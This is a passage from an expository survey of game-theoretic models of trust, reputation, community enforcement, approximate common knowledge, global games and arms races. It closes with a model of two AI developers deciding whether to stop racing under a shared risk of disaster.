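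This comparison is better evidence for guilt than a simple correlation, because the experimenters decided whose answers to disclose. But the questionnaire was hypothetical and unpaid, and Bob may share to seem consistent if he knows that Ann has read his answers. Still, the comparison suggests that common knowledge can help cooperation when it concerns the trusted person's conscience, although common knowledge that Bob is rational and selfish would have ended cooperation.

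### Trust as a stock

Some writers model trust as a stock that builds up when a partner behaves well and runs down when they don't. In the game proposed by Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman (2025), in *The Trust-Building Game*, Ann tries to win Bob's trust over many rounds. In each round she can send a costly signal of reliability, such as a guarantee or a one-sided favour. Bob's trust T, which lies between 0 and 1, then changes by the rule

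new T = λ × old T + (1 − λ) × a,

where a is 1 if she sends the signal and 0 if she doesn't. The parameter λ measures how long his memory is, and he cooperates once T reaches a threshold.

Suppose T starts at 0, the threshold is 0.5 and Ann signals in every round. Bob's trust reaches the threshold after one round if λ is 0.3, but only after seven if it is 0.9. The longer memory also makes him more forgiving, since a single lapse reduces full trust to 0.9 when λ is 0.9, but to 0.3 when λ is 0.3.

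This rule gives good and bad conduct equal weight. *Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition* (Pant and Yu, 2025) instead lets trust grow at a rate of about 0.10 and fall at about 0.30, and adds a record of past violations that limits how far trust can recover. In their simulations, trust falls about three times as fast as it grows, mostly because of the rates they chose. Their comparison with the history of the Renault–Nissan alliance, where the model matched 49 of 60 points, is more informative.

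The payoffs in the trust-building game make it a poor model of exposure. Bob gains if he trusts Ann while she is signalling, and gets zero in every other case. He loses nothing by misplaced trust, so he has no reason to wait for a threshold before trusting her. Ann earns a profit when she signals and Bob trusts her, and nothing when she doesn't signal. If she stopped signalling, she would lose that profit and Bob would trust her less, yet Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman state that she should stop once T is high enough.

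They also claim that their game cannot be reduced to a reputation model, in which Bob would update a belief about Ann's fixed, hidden type. Their proof lists differences between the two models' definitions, such as that T is not a probability and that nobody in their game has a hidden type. These differences do not rule out a reputation model in which Bob's belief always changes exactly as T does.

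The claim does hold against the simplest reputation model. Suppose Bob thinks Ann is equally likely to be a reliable type, which signals in 90 per cent of rounds, or an unreliable type, which signals in 30 per cent. After one signal and one lapse, in either order, he thinks there is a 30 per cent chance she is reliable. But if T starts at 0.5 and λ is 0.5, a lapse followed by a signal leaves T at 0.625, while a signal followed by a lapse leaves it at 0.375.

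However, a type's behaviour can also depend on what has happened so far, as tit-for-tat does. Let T be the probability Bob gives to Ann being reliable. Suppose the reliable type signals with probability λT + 1 − λ, and the unreliable type with probability λT. The overall probability of a signal is then T, and Bayes' rule gives Bob these new beliefs:

- after a signal, T(λT + 1 − λ)/T = λT + 1 − λ
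- after a lapse, T(λ − λT)/(1 − T) = λT.

The trust-building rule gives these same values. So if T and λ are strictly between 0 and 1, a belief about a fixed hidden type can follow exactly the same path as the stock, and the claim is false as stated. The types this requires are not very strange, since both become more reliable as Bob trusts them more, much as guilt-averse people would.

Trust that rises and falls with conduct could therefore be either a stock or a belief, so it helps to see how people respond to other information. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game*, a meta-analysis of 68 studies with more than 8,000 participants, found that how often a partner repaid had by far the largest influence on how people learned to trust. But prior information about the partner's trustworthiness or morality could also affect how much they learned. A belief about the partner's type can change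 directly in response to such information, while a stock that changes only with conduct can reflect it only in its starting level.

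## Reputation among many players who seldom meet twice

Ann can learn from experience whether to trust Bob only if she keeps meeting him. In a large community she may not meet him again for years, or may not recognise him when she does. If he takes advantage of her, she can't punish him herself, so his reasons to cooperate must come from what other people will do. Game theorists call this community enforcement.

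### Contagious punishment

Suppose strangers pair off at random in every round to play the prisoner's dilemma. They see what their partner does, but they don't know who the partner is and learn nothing about the other pairs. Michihiro Kandori showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) that such a community can still cooperate. Players cooperate until they see a defection, and from then on defect against everyone. If Ann defects on Bob, both of them defect in the next round, and so do their new partners in the round after that. The number of defectors can double each round, so cooperation in a community of 100 could collapse in seven rounds.

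Ann gains by defecting until the contagion reaches the players she meets, so deterring her requires a higher probability of another round, δ, than in a two-player game. With the payoffs used here, δ must be at least about 0.69 in a community of four that relies on contagion, compared with 1/2 for two players.

The weak point is Bob's willingness to pass the punishment on. If he has just seen the first defection in a large community, he believes that almost everyone else is still cooperating. Defecting would speed up a collapse that will hurt him too, so he may prefer to keep cooperating. Pei (2023) explains in *Lecture 16* that Kandori's equilibrium avoids this problem only if a player who cooperates with a defector loses a great deal, and that the loss required becomes implausibly large as the community grows. A single accidental defection also ends cooperation permanently.

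Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, dealt with both problems. In one version, everyone sees the same random number after each round, and if it is high enough, they all return to cooperation. Ellison sets the chance of this amnesty so that players are only just deterred from defecting first. Once somebody has defected, a further defector does less damage, because the contagion would have reached many of the same people anyway, so Bob prefers to defect too. The chance of an amnesty affects these calculations in the same way as a lower δ. If plain contagion would just deter Ann at a δ of 0.9 and the true δ is 0.99, the right chance of an amnesty is 1 − 0.9/0.99, or about 9 per cent per round.

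### A few committed defectors

Amnesties work after accidents because everyone can expect the others to cooperate again, but they fail if some player always defects, because that player restarts the contagion at once. Ellison warned that one such player would defeat contagious strategies, and that it was fairly implausible to assume a large population had none.

*A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) proves that no strategy can sustain much cooperation in a large anonymous community, even one that tolerates some defection and ends cooperation only when defection becomes too common. Suppose that each of 10,000 players has a 1 per cent chance of being a type that always defects, and that Ann is rational but decides to defect in every round. The other players then respond exactly as if she were one more committed defector. But nobody knows how many committed defectors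 there are, and 101 is about as likely as 100. Her decision therefore changes the probability of any given response from the others by at most 4 percentage points. She loses little by defecting, and she gains in every round in which she would otherwise have cooperated. In equilibrium she can't gain by switching to constant defection, so rational players must already be defecting most of the time.

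If Δ is the largest change in probability that Ann can cause, the theorem implies that in a large community with the payoffs used here, rational players cooperate at most a fraction 6Δ of the time.

| Players, each with a 1% chance of being a committed defector | Δ | Most that rational players can cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | No limit |
| 10,000 | 4% | 24% of the time |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4% | 2.4% of the time |

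These limits apply however patient the players are. They depend on uncertainty about the number of committed defectors, because if everyone knew the exact number, an extra defector would be noticeable.

A small doubt about types has the opposite effect in the two-player model of Kreps and colleagues, where the suspected type is cooperative and Bob has a reputation to protect. In the anonymous community, nobody can later trace a defection to Bob, so he has no reputation to lose.

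### Names and blacklists

If players can recognise each other, each pair can treat its meetings as a separate game and play grim within it. A committed defector then costs each partner only one bad round. Suppose there are N players. By defecting on Bob, Ann gains 2 points now and loses 2 at each later meeting with him, and she meets him in a given round with probability 1/(N − 1). Leaving aside the committed defectors, cooperation is worthwhile when

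δ / [(1 − δ)(N − 1)] ≥ 1, that is, when N ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

Since 1/(1 − δ) is also the expected number of rounds, the group must be no larger than that number. Ten players need a δ of at least 0.9, and a thousand need at least 0.999.

In much larger groups, others must punish Bob on Ann's behalf. *Communication and Community Enforcement* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that this is impossible if committed defectors may be present and players communicate only through how they play. A choice between cooperating and defecting conveys one bit of information, but keeping track of N people takes a number of bits proportional to N, so news of a defection spreads too slowly for the threat of punishment to deter it.

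Conversation solves the problem if, before each game, partners exchange blacklists of people who have defected and then refuse to cooperate with anyone listed. The number of people who have heard about Bob can roughly double each round, so the news could reach a million people in about 20 rounds. The rule for listing someone must protect players who punish defectors. If every defection counted, Ann would be blacklisted for refusing to cooperate with Bob. One solution is to list only people who defect on a cooperating partner.

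The messages also have to name a sizeable share of the population. A general warning that defection is increasing would only bring back collective punishment.

Simple blacklists are not quite an equilibrium. If Ann hears of so many defectors that she thinks Bob may be the only other rational player, she should defect on him too, because they will hardly ever meet again. The players also can't simply agree to stop cooperating when rational players seem rare. Ann would have to guess whether Bob believes they are rare, and whether he thinks she believes it, and cooperation could unravel. Sugaya and Wolitzky therefore construct a more complicated equilibrium, in which players cooperate only after learning from others that enough people are rational, and the community excuses anyone who failed to learn it. They assume that committed defectors communicate in their own interest, not to harm others.

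### Image scores and standing

Kandori also proved that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if everyone carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes systematically with their conduct. Biologists study similar labels without assuming that anyone is rational. In their models, a strategy spreads through the population if it earns more than others. Cooperation can arise through indirect reciprocity, in which Ann helps Bob and somebody who knows about it later helps Ann.

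*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes the image score that Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund gave each player. The score rises by one point when the player helps and falls by one when they refuse, and players help only those with a positive score. In a simpler version, a player counts as good after helping and bad after refusing.

Suppose that helping costs the donor c and gives the recipient b. Players know a partner's record with probability q, and they help unless they know it is bad. If almost everyone behaves this way, a player who helps earns b − c from giving once and receiving once. A player who never helps receives b only when the partner doesn't know their record, which is worth (1 − q)b. Helping is therefore the better strategy when

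b − c > (1 − q)b, that is, when q > c/b.

The payoffs come from *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes*. In an experiment with Swiss students, Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski set the cost of helping at 2 francs and the benefit at 4, so q would have to be above 1/2 for a helper to earn more than a defector. If q is 0.8, a helper earns 2 francs and a defector earns 0.80. If q is 0.4, the defector earns 2.40.

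This condition concerns sustaining cooperation, which is harder to start. At a q of 0.8, conditional helpers earn less than defectors until they make up a quarter of the population, because they keep helping defectors whose records they don't know. Artificial agents might supply the missing helpers. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) report in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that, in models of mixed populations, agents that direct their cooperation towards people with good reputations can trigger large-scale cooperation.

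Image scoring, like a careless blacklist, penalizes Ann for refusing to help a defector. Yet helping defectors erodes cooperation, as Roberts (2015) explains in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*. In Roberts's simulations, cooperation rose and collapsed in cycles when partners were random, but was almost complete when players could choose whom to help.

Another remedy is to take the recipient's reputation into account. *Words are not Wind* (Krellner and Han, 2025) discusses two successful rules that do this, staying and standing.

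| What Ann does | Image scoring | Staying | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good player | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good player | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad player | Good | No change | Good |
| Refuses a bad player | Bad | No change | No change |

Both rules let Ann punish Bob without losing her good reputation, but only if observers agree that he is bad. Suppose Carol missed Bob's defection. She still thinks Bob is good, so when Ann refuses to help him, Carol judges Ann to be bad and later refuses to help her. Dave, who still thinks Ann is good, then judges Carol to be bad. One missed observation can damage the reputations of several cooperative people.

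Records are also less useful when people can edit their own. Pei (2025) proves in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* that players who can add or remove entries will almost never cooperate if they live long enough.

### Promises made in public

Krellner and Han avoid the need for agreement by having observers judge people only on whether they keep their promises. When two players meet, each decides whether to offer a commitment to cooperate. If both offer, they announce a joint commitment, and each gives up some payoff to make it. They then play the prisoner's dilemma. Observers think well of anyone who cooperates after a joint commitment and badly of anyone who defects. Without a joint commitment, they ignore what happened.

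Ann can now protect herself from Bob by declining to commit, and nobody thinks worse of her for it. Carol and Dave can disagree about Bob and still judge Ann the same way, as long as they both know whether she made a promise. The model assumes that everyone always knows whether a player made a promise, though people may misperceive whether the player kept it. Because no court has to enforce the promise, Krellner and Han think the model could apply to defensive alliances between states. Public pledges by AI companies have a similar form.

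In one simulation, 100 players sometimes copied more successful players and sometimes switched strategy at random. At the start, everybody defected and nobody made promises. In the standard version, players cooperated more than 70 per cent of the time in almost every case where the benefit exceeded the combined costs of cooperating and committing. Unlike conditional helpers under image scoring, players who cooperate only after a joint commitment lose nothing to players who never commit.

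The most common strategy was usually to commit only with trusted partners and keep the promise. There were also naive players, who committed with anyone, and a few fakers, who made promises and broke them. When the benefit was very large compared with the cost of committing, naive players became more common, fakers exploited them, and cooperation declined. Krellner and Han therefore suggest that deliberately expensive commitments, such as extravagant weddings, might be useful.

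Although everyone defected at the start of these simulations, they all had good opinions of each other. If they had begun by distrusting each other, cautious players would never have offered to commit, and without commitments to judge, nobody could have earned a better reputation. Breaking the deadlock would have taken at least two naive players who kept a promise to each other in public. An individual whom nobody trusts is similarly stuck unless there are naive players willing to commit. Krellner and Han propose giving people credit for cooperating without a promise, so that they could regain trust.

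### Small groups and large communities

Small groups whose members know each other can avoid most of these difficulties. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note in *Sustaining Cooperation* that people in such groups can observe each other accurately and exclude anyone who misbehaves. Such groups also cope better when cooperation sometimes fails through bad luck.

Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, compare fixed pairs with a large community in which players see their partners' records of success and failure. A joint project can succeed only if both partners cooperate, and even then it sometimes fails. The table uses their formulas, with a failure rate of 10 per cent, to show the highest average payoff that very patient players can reach, as a share of what they would get if everyone always cooperated. Mutual defection has a payoff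 of zero. The temptation is the gain from defecting on a cooperator divided by the gain from mutual cooperation.

| Temptation | Fixed pair | Community | Community where players can refuse to interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98% | 94% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 69% | 89% |
| 1 | 89% | 0% | 79% |

The prisoner's dilemma used here has a temptation of 1, so any bad luck rules out cooperation in the community unless players can avoid each other. To deter defection, the community must sometimes stop cooperating with people whose projects fail. Their new partners' projects then fail too, which damages the partners' records. Refusing to interact prevents this, because it doesn't count as a failure. The results exclude equilibria in which two partners both defect when cooperating would also be an equilibrium and better for both. Without this restriction, a community can sometimes do as well as fixed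 pairs.

Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that large communities are better suited to low-stakes dealings, on the usual assumption that higher stakes make defection relatively more tempting. A large community may still be worthwhile if it offers more choice of partners or more specialised skills. A community threatened by committed defectors can divide into smaller groups, but Sugaya and Wolitzky point out in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* that its members then give up some of the gains from trade.

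*Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) shows that a large population cannot sustain voluntary contributions to a public good if some people never contribute, even if it can identify and reward those who do.

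## How doubts spread when a fact is almost common knowledge

Cooperation in a large community can break down when Ann has to guess what Bob believes about the other players and what he thinks she believes. Two people can have the same problem, even if both are rational and neither wants to exploit the other. In the stag hunt, Ann should hunt stag only if she thinks there is more than a 3/4 chance that Bob will. If his choice depends on what he knows, she has to consider what he knows and what he thinks she knows.

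### The electronic mail game

In 1989 Ariel Rubinstein described a game in which two players can exchange a hundred messages about an opportunity and still fail to act on it. In a version with the stag-hunt payoffs, there is a 90 per cent chance of a stag in the forest. If there is none, anyone who hunts stag gets 0, while a hare is still worth 3.

Only Ann can see whether there is a stag. If there is, her computer automatically e-mails Bob's, his computer confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one is lost. Each player sees how many messages their own computer has sent and then chooses what to hunt.

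When there is a stag, 99 messages arrive on average, and each adds a level of knowledge. After the first, both players know about the stag. After the second, Ann knows that Bob knows, and after the third, Bob knows that she knows that he knows. Yet rational players always hunt hare:

1. If there is no stag, Ann hunts hare.
2. If Bob receives nothing, either there is no stag (10 per cent) or Ann's first message got lost (0.9 per cent). He therefore thinks there is a 92 per cent chance that there is no stag, and hunts hare.
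3. Suppose Ann sees a stag but gets no confirmation. Either her message got lost (a 1 per cent chance) or it arrived and Bob's confirmation got lost (0.99 per cent). The first explanation is slightly more likely, at 50.3 per cent, and if it is true, Bob hunts hare. The chance that he hunts stag is at most 49.7 per cent, so she hunts hare.
4. Suppose Bob receives Ann's first message but no reply to his confirmation. There is a 50.3 per cent chance that the confirmation got lost, in which case Ann hunts hare by step 3. So he hunts hare too.

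However many messages arrive, a player who gets no reply still thinks it slightly more likely that their last message was lost than that the reply was.

Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, tell a similar story about two generals planning a joint attack, and show that the generals fail to coordinate because they are free to choose. Suppose Ann and Bob could commit to a rule that she hunts stag whenever she sees one and he does whenever he receives a message. They would hunt different animals only 0.9 per cent of the time and average almost 3.9 points each. But when Ann sees a stag and gets no confirmation, she would rather break the rule. This happens less than 2 per cent of the time, but once Bob expects it, he wants an extra message before he hunts stag, and the same reasoning repeats.

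A less reliable connection can help the players cooperate. If half of all messages got lost, Bob would learn little from silence. He would still think there was an 82 per cent chance of a stag, so he could hunt stag whether or not he had heard from Ann, and she could join him whenever there was one. *Faulty Communication* (Morris 2002) shows that the coordination problem persists with more realistic timing, and with more than two players who meet publicly but never all together.

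### Weakening knowledge instead of cutting it short

*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* replaces the exchange of confirmations with a mediator who informs both players in the same way. Suppose a forester sees the stag and e-mails each player once, and each message again has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost. If Ann gets her message, she is 99 per cent sure that Bob got his, so both can hunt stag whenever they hear from the forester. They then cooperate 98 per cent of the time when there is a stag, although neither ever knows that the other knows about it.

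The concept that explains this difference comes from Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*. As Burrell and Schoenebeck (2020), in *Relaxing Common Belief for Social Networks*, explain, earlier attempts to make common knowledge more realistic had cut the chain off after a large number of levels. Monderer and Samet kept every level but replaced "knows" with "believes with probability at least p". Write B(A) for the event that both players give A a probability of at least p. Then A is common p-belief when

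B(A) and B(B(A)) and B(B(B(A))) and so on

all hold.

An easier way to check this uses p-evident events. An event is p-evident if both players give it a probability of at least p whenever it happens. A is common p-belief if a p-evident event happens and, whenever that event happens, both players give A a probability of at least p. In the forester's case, the event that both messages arrived is 0.99-evident and happens only if there is a stag, so when both messages arrive, it is common 0.99-belief that there is a stag.

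No such event exists in the electronic mail game. Any event that happens only when there is a stag requires some minimum number of messages to arrive, possibly zero. When exactly that many arrive, the sender of the last one can't tell whether it arrived or got lost, and therefore gives the event a probability of at most 49.7 per cent. If the minimum is zero and no message arrives, Bob gives the event a probability of at most 8 per cent.

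The required p depends on the payoffs. If a lone stag hunter gets nothing, it is the value of a hare divided by each player's share of the stag, or 3/4 here. For generals who gain 1 from a successful attack and lose 9 from a failed one, it is 9/10. Rational players can hunt stag together only if the presence of a stag is common 3/4-belief. Common 7/8-belief is always enough, because if Ann thinks there is at least a 7/8 chance that there is a stag and at least a 7/8 chance that Bob is ready to hunt it, she must give at least a 3/4 chance to both being true.

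Common p-belief approximates common knowledge because players need only enough confidence to act, and they have it at every level of belief about each other's beliefs. A long chain of confirmations, by contrast, leaves one player with about an even chance of being wrong about the last link. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) compares common p-belief with a chain in which Ann believes that Bob believes that she believes something, and so on, each with probability p. The two are the same when p is 1. When p is lower, the chain can hold almost always while common p-belief fails, because a player can be confident of two things separately but not of both together.

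The same reasoning applies to the repeated prisoner's dilemma if the players don't know how patient their partners are. Maor and Solan (2018), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, consider players who either play grim or always defect. Each must be patient enough to cooperate, think it likely enough that the other is too, think it likely enough that the other thinks so, and so on. With the payoffs used here, a player with discount factor δ should cooperate if the probability that the partner will is at least

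(1 − δ) / (3δ − 1).

This is 50 per cent when δ is 0.6 but only 6 per cent when δ is 0.9, so patient players can tolerate much more doubt about each other.

### Small errors about payoffs

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that doubts can spread in a similar way if the players are slightly unsure of the payoffs. In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) call a game global if each player observes the true situation with a small private error. Such games often have only one equilibrium, even where common knowledge of the payoffs would allow several.

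Suppose the value of a hare can vary, while a shared stag is still worth 4 to each player. At first, all hare values in a wide range seem equally likely to Ann and Bob. They then make separate estimates, each within 0.1 of the true value. If the hare's value were common knowledge and lay between 0 and 4, there would be two equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare.

If Ann's estimate is above 4, she hunts hare whatever Bob does. If it is exactly 4, there is a 1/2 chance that Bob's estimate is higher and that he hunts hare, so hunting stag is worth at most 2 to her and she hunts hare too. In fact, she does so at any estimate above 3.85. Bob reasons in the same way, which lowers her limit to 3.73, then to 3.62, and so on. A similar process works upwards from estimates below 0, where hares cost more to catch than they are worth and everyone hunts stag. The two processes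 meet at a cutoff, x, where Ann is indifferent. At that point Bob's estimate is equally likely to be above or below hers, so

x = 4 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 2.

Each player therefore hunts stag when their estimate of a hare's value is below 2 and hare when it is above. In the original stag hunt a hare is worth 3, so both hunt hare, even though each knows this value to within 0.1 and would prefer to share a stag. Reducing the errors to a thousandth would not change the cutoff.

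Players in this game choose the action that is best against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action, which game theorists call the risk-dominant action. In *Global Games*, Yildiz analyses two partners deciding whether to invest in a project that is worth *x* to each if both invest and *x* − 1 to a partner who invests alone. By the same reasoning, they invest if *x* is above 1/2.

Private errors can also help cooperation. If a hare is worth 1, common knowledge of the payoffs allows an equilibrium in which both hunt hare, but with small private errors they both hunt stag. The electronic mail game has almost the same dividing line between hunting hare and hunting stag. If a hare were worth 1.5, Ann would need only a 3/8 chance that Bob will hunt stag, so a 49.7 per cent chance would be enough for her to hunt stag without a confirmation.

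### How fear spreads in an arms race

Thomas Schelling described in 1960 how a householder and a burglar who both have guns might shoot although neither wants to, because each fears that the other is afraid. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, turned this idea into a model of two governments that decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. In this example, c is a government's cost of arming, which its rival doesn't know:

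| | Rival arms | Rival does not arm |
|---|---|---|
| **Government arms** | −c | 0.08 − c |
| **Government does not arm** | −10 | 0 |

Suppose c is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 8, independently for each government. One per cent of governments have a cost below 0.08 and arm whatever the rival does. The other 99 per cent would like neither side to arm, but would arm if they were sure that the rival was going to. If p is the probability that the rival arms, a government arms when

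c < 10p + 0.08(1 − p).

With p at 1 per cent, this includes every government with a cost below 0.18, or 2.2 per cent of them. That raises p to 2.2 per cent, which is enough to make 3.8 per cent arm, and at the next step 5.7 per cent. After eleven such steps more than half of all governments arm, and after fourteen they all do. The governments reason through these steps before either has built anything, and universal arming is the only equilibrium.

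Starting with fewer aggressive governments only adds more steps. How far arming spreads depends on how common governments with slightly higher costs are. It reaches everyone if, for every c, the share of governments with a cost below c is at least c/10. In the example this share is c/8. If it were (c/8)² instead, low costs would be rarer. With a gain from arming alone of 0.8, 1 per cent of governments would again arm whatever happens, but the spread would stop at 1.3 per cent. Everyone arming would still be an equilibrium, but there would also be one in which almost no government arms.

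The political scientist Robert Jervis had argued that arms races of this kind depend partly on irrationality. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, every government is rational, and the arms race comes from uncertainty about costs. Both governments must be very unsure of each other's costs. If each were almost sure that its rival's cost was close to 4, or if one government's cost were public, peace would be an equilibrium as long as aggressive governments were rare. In a global game, by contrast, tiny errors in the players' estimates are enough, because both are estimating the same thing.

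### When talk stops the spread

A government that says it won't arm may still plan to, because it wants its rival to stay unarmed either way. Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that this makes communication especially difficult in a stag hunt. The obvious arrangement is for governments with low arming costs to announce that they are hawks and for the others to announce that they are doves. This fails because the toughest governments would pretend to be doves if an announcement of toughness made the rival arm.

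Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which talk works anyway. Both governments speak at the same time. Those with middling-low costs say "hawk", while those with the lowest costs and the large majority with higher costs say "dove". What happens next depends on the two messages:

- If both say "hawk", neither arms.
- If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both arm.
- If both say "dove", the governments with the lowest costs arm and the others do not.

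Each government has a reason to send the message expected of it. One with a very low cost of arming mainly wants an unarmed rival, and saying "dove" gives it the best chance of that. One with a high cost also says "dove", because "hawk" would usually lead to an arms race. One with a middling-low cost cares most about matching its rival's choice. Its cost is low enough that it doesn't want to risk being caught unarmed, and saying "hawk" removes that risk because both sides then make the same choice.

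The talk stops the spread by separating out the governments that say "hawk". Without talk, they would arm for fear of the most aggressive governments, and other governments would arm for fear of them. After two "dove" messages, each side knows that its rival isn't one of them. The remaining danger is a very aggressive government pretending to be a dove, and if such governments are rare enough, others can afford to trust it. Solving Baliga and Sjöström's equations for the first example gives these results:

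| Governments that arm whatever happens | Neither arms, without talk | Neither arms, with talk | Only one arms | Both arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| 0.01% | 0% | 95% | 4% | 1% |

The last two columns also refer to the equilibrium with talk. Some peaceful governments get caught unarmed, as in every equilibrium where an arms race is not certain. Baliga and Sjöström compare the aggressive governments that say "dove" to Hitler, who agreed in 1935 to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one but did not intend to keep the agreement. They think the test ban treaty of 1963 may have involved sincere doves on both sides.

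Talk does not guarantee success, because it is still an equilibrium for everyone to ignore the messages and arm. It is useless in a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides want to arm whatever they hear. It also cannot solve the problem if the danger comes from faulty warning systems, as in Schelling's formal model. States can also send signals that require a sacrifice, which are harder to fake.

### What people notice

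*The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) reviews experiments in which people treated common knowledge differently from other knowledge, making different choices after a public announcement than after private messages about what others know. But people have trouble telling one finite level of shared knowledge from another. To test whether people can tell a finite level from common knowledge, Bolander and colleagues ran an experiment with 680 online participants and 122 Danish students.

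Two colleagues arrive at work between 8:10 and 9:10, always ten minutes apart, and each knows only their own arrival time. If both arrive before 9:00, they would like to meet in the canteen. Otherwise both should go to their offices. Going to different places is far worse for them than missing a coffee, especially if they said they were confident of making the same choice.

A player who arrives at 8:50 should go to the office, since the other may arrive at 9:00. One who arrives at 8:40 should do the same, because the other may arrive at 8:50, and so on back to 8:10. The players can rule out a mismatch only if both always go to the office. Two online players who did this with full confidence would each keep $9.80 of their $10 bonus over ten rounds.

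The online players kept $2.36 on average, and only 46 of 340 pairs finished the ten rounds with any money left. Across all the sessions, players chose the canteen about half the time when they arrived at 8:50 and about 90 per cent of the time when they arrived at 8:40. When one of the pair arrived at 8:50, the two players made different choices almost half the time. Players' choices hardly changed with experience.

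These choices alone do not show that the players failed to follow the argument. If nearly everyone who arrives at 8:20 or 8:40 goes to the canteen, a perfect reasoner who arrives at 8:30 should go there too. The players' answers to later questions are better evidence. Bolander and colleagues asked at what time it would be safe to go to the canteen if the players could agree on one beforehand. Fewer than 4 per cent correctly answered that no such time exists. When asked to imagine arriving at 8:10, 89 per cent said it was common knowledge that both had arrived before 9:00, though some may have understood "common knowledge" in its everyday sense.

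This supports the objection that real players don't reason through long chains, so the electronic mail game should not stop them from cooperating. If Bob assumes that Ann will hunt stag whenever she sees one, he hunts stag after one message. If Ann expects this, she needs one confirmation, and if Bob thinks one step further, he needs a second message from her. All three messages arrive 97 per cent of the time. Players who think only a few steps ahead would nearly always catch the stag, while perfect reasoners never would.

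However, doubt can do a lot of damage without spreading far. The canteen players lost most of their money although their doubts hardly reached 8:40. People also do not always need a chain of reasoning to reach its conclusion. In the arms-race example, a government with a cost of 2 arms if it thinks there is more than a 19 per cent chance that its rival will, and it could base that estimate on experience. *Coordination, Communication, and Common Knowledge* (Morris 2002) defends the puzzles as useful for understanding how people coordinate under uncertainty and what communication does for them. Burrell and Schoenebeck add that people probably do not think about endless levels of belief, and that evident events describe their reasoning more realistically.

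Some of the puzzles may come from the definition of common knowledge. If a message takes either one or two seconds to arrive and the receiver doesn't know when it was sent, its content may never become common knowledge in the usual sense, which requires both people to acquire that knowledge at the same moment. Yet people act on such messages without difficulty. In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Gonczarowski and Moses (2024) therefore propose a definition based on what Ann knows when she sends the message and what Bob knows when he receives it. Under this definition, a message that is certain to arrive creates common knowledge even if it takes hours. The electronic mail game remains a problem because each message in it might never arrive.

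## Two AI developers who doubt each other's rationality

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. If each company wants to stop provided the other does too, they are in a stag hunt. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask how two such companies could still race until disaster strikes.

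Suppose Ann and Bob each run an AI company. Each company's technology advances at a constant speed until its owner stops, and neither owner can restart. A company's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's does. While at least one company is advancing, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits. The hazard, or risk of disaster per unit of time, depends only on the more advanced technology, so neither Ann nor Bob can end the danger by stopping alone. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

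In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, the discount rate r is 0.1 and the hazard λ is 1. Advancing makes a company's profits grow at a rate α of 0.5, and a rival's advance shrinks them at a rate β of 0.25. The paper gives no unit of time, but if the unit is a year, a race has a 63 per cent chance of ending in disaster within one year and 78 per cent within 18 months. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, treats a similar figure, 75 per cent over 18 months, as the upper end of a range, so the technology in the example is very dangerous.

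The table shows Ann's expected payoff, in multiples of her current annual profit, if she and Bob each choose once and never find out what the other did.

| | Bob stops | Bob never stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann stops** | 10 | 0.74 |
| **Ann never stops** | 1.67 | 1.18 |

If both stop, Ann's profit stays constant, and at a discount rate of 0.1 it is worth ten times its annual value. If both race, her profit grows at 0.25 a year, but she must discount it for the chance of disaster as well as for time, which gives 1/(0.1 + 1 − 0.25) = 1.18. If she stops alone, her profit shrinks while the danger continues, which gives 1/(0.1 + 1 + 0.25) = 0.74. In this simple version, she should stop if she thinks there is more than about a 5 per cent chance that Bob will, compared with 75 per cent in the stag hunt with hares worth 3.

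If the hazard were lower, between 0.25 and 0.5, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Ann and Bob would each prefer that both stop rather than both race, but each would gain by carrying on after the other had stopped. Below 0.25, they would prefer that both race.

Fudenberg and Koh also state that the discount rate must exceed the growth of profits in a joint race. Their example breaks this condition, with a discount rate of 0.1 and profit growth of 0.25, but the formulas still work because the high hazard keeps every expected payoff finite.

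### How backward induction ends the race

In the basic version of the model, Ann and Bob see each other's decisions immediately, and their rationality is common knowledge. The hazard can start low and rise as the technology advances. To find out how far the race can go, Fudenberg and Koh first ask when Ann would stop if Bob's technology were frozen at the level the two have reached. Advancing a little further would raise all her future profits by some percentage, but she would risk losing them all. She should therefore stop once the hazard is at least as high as the percentage gain.

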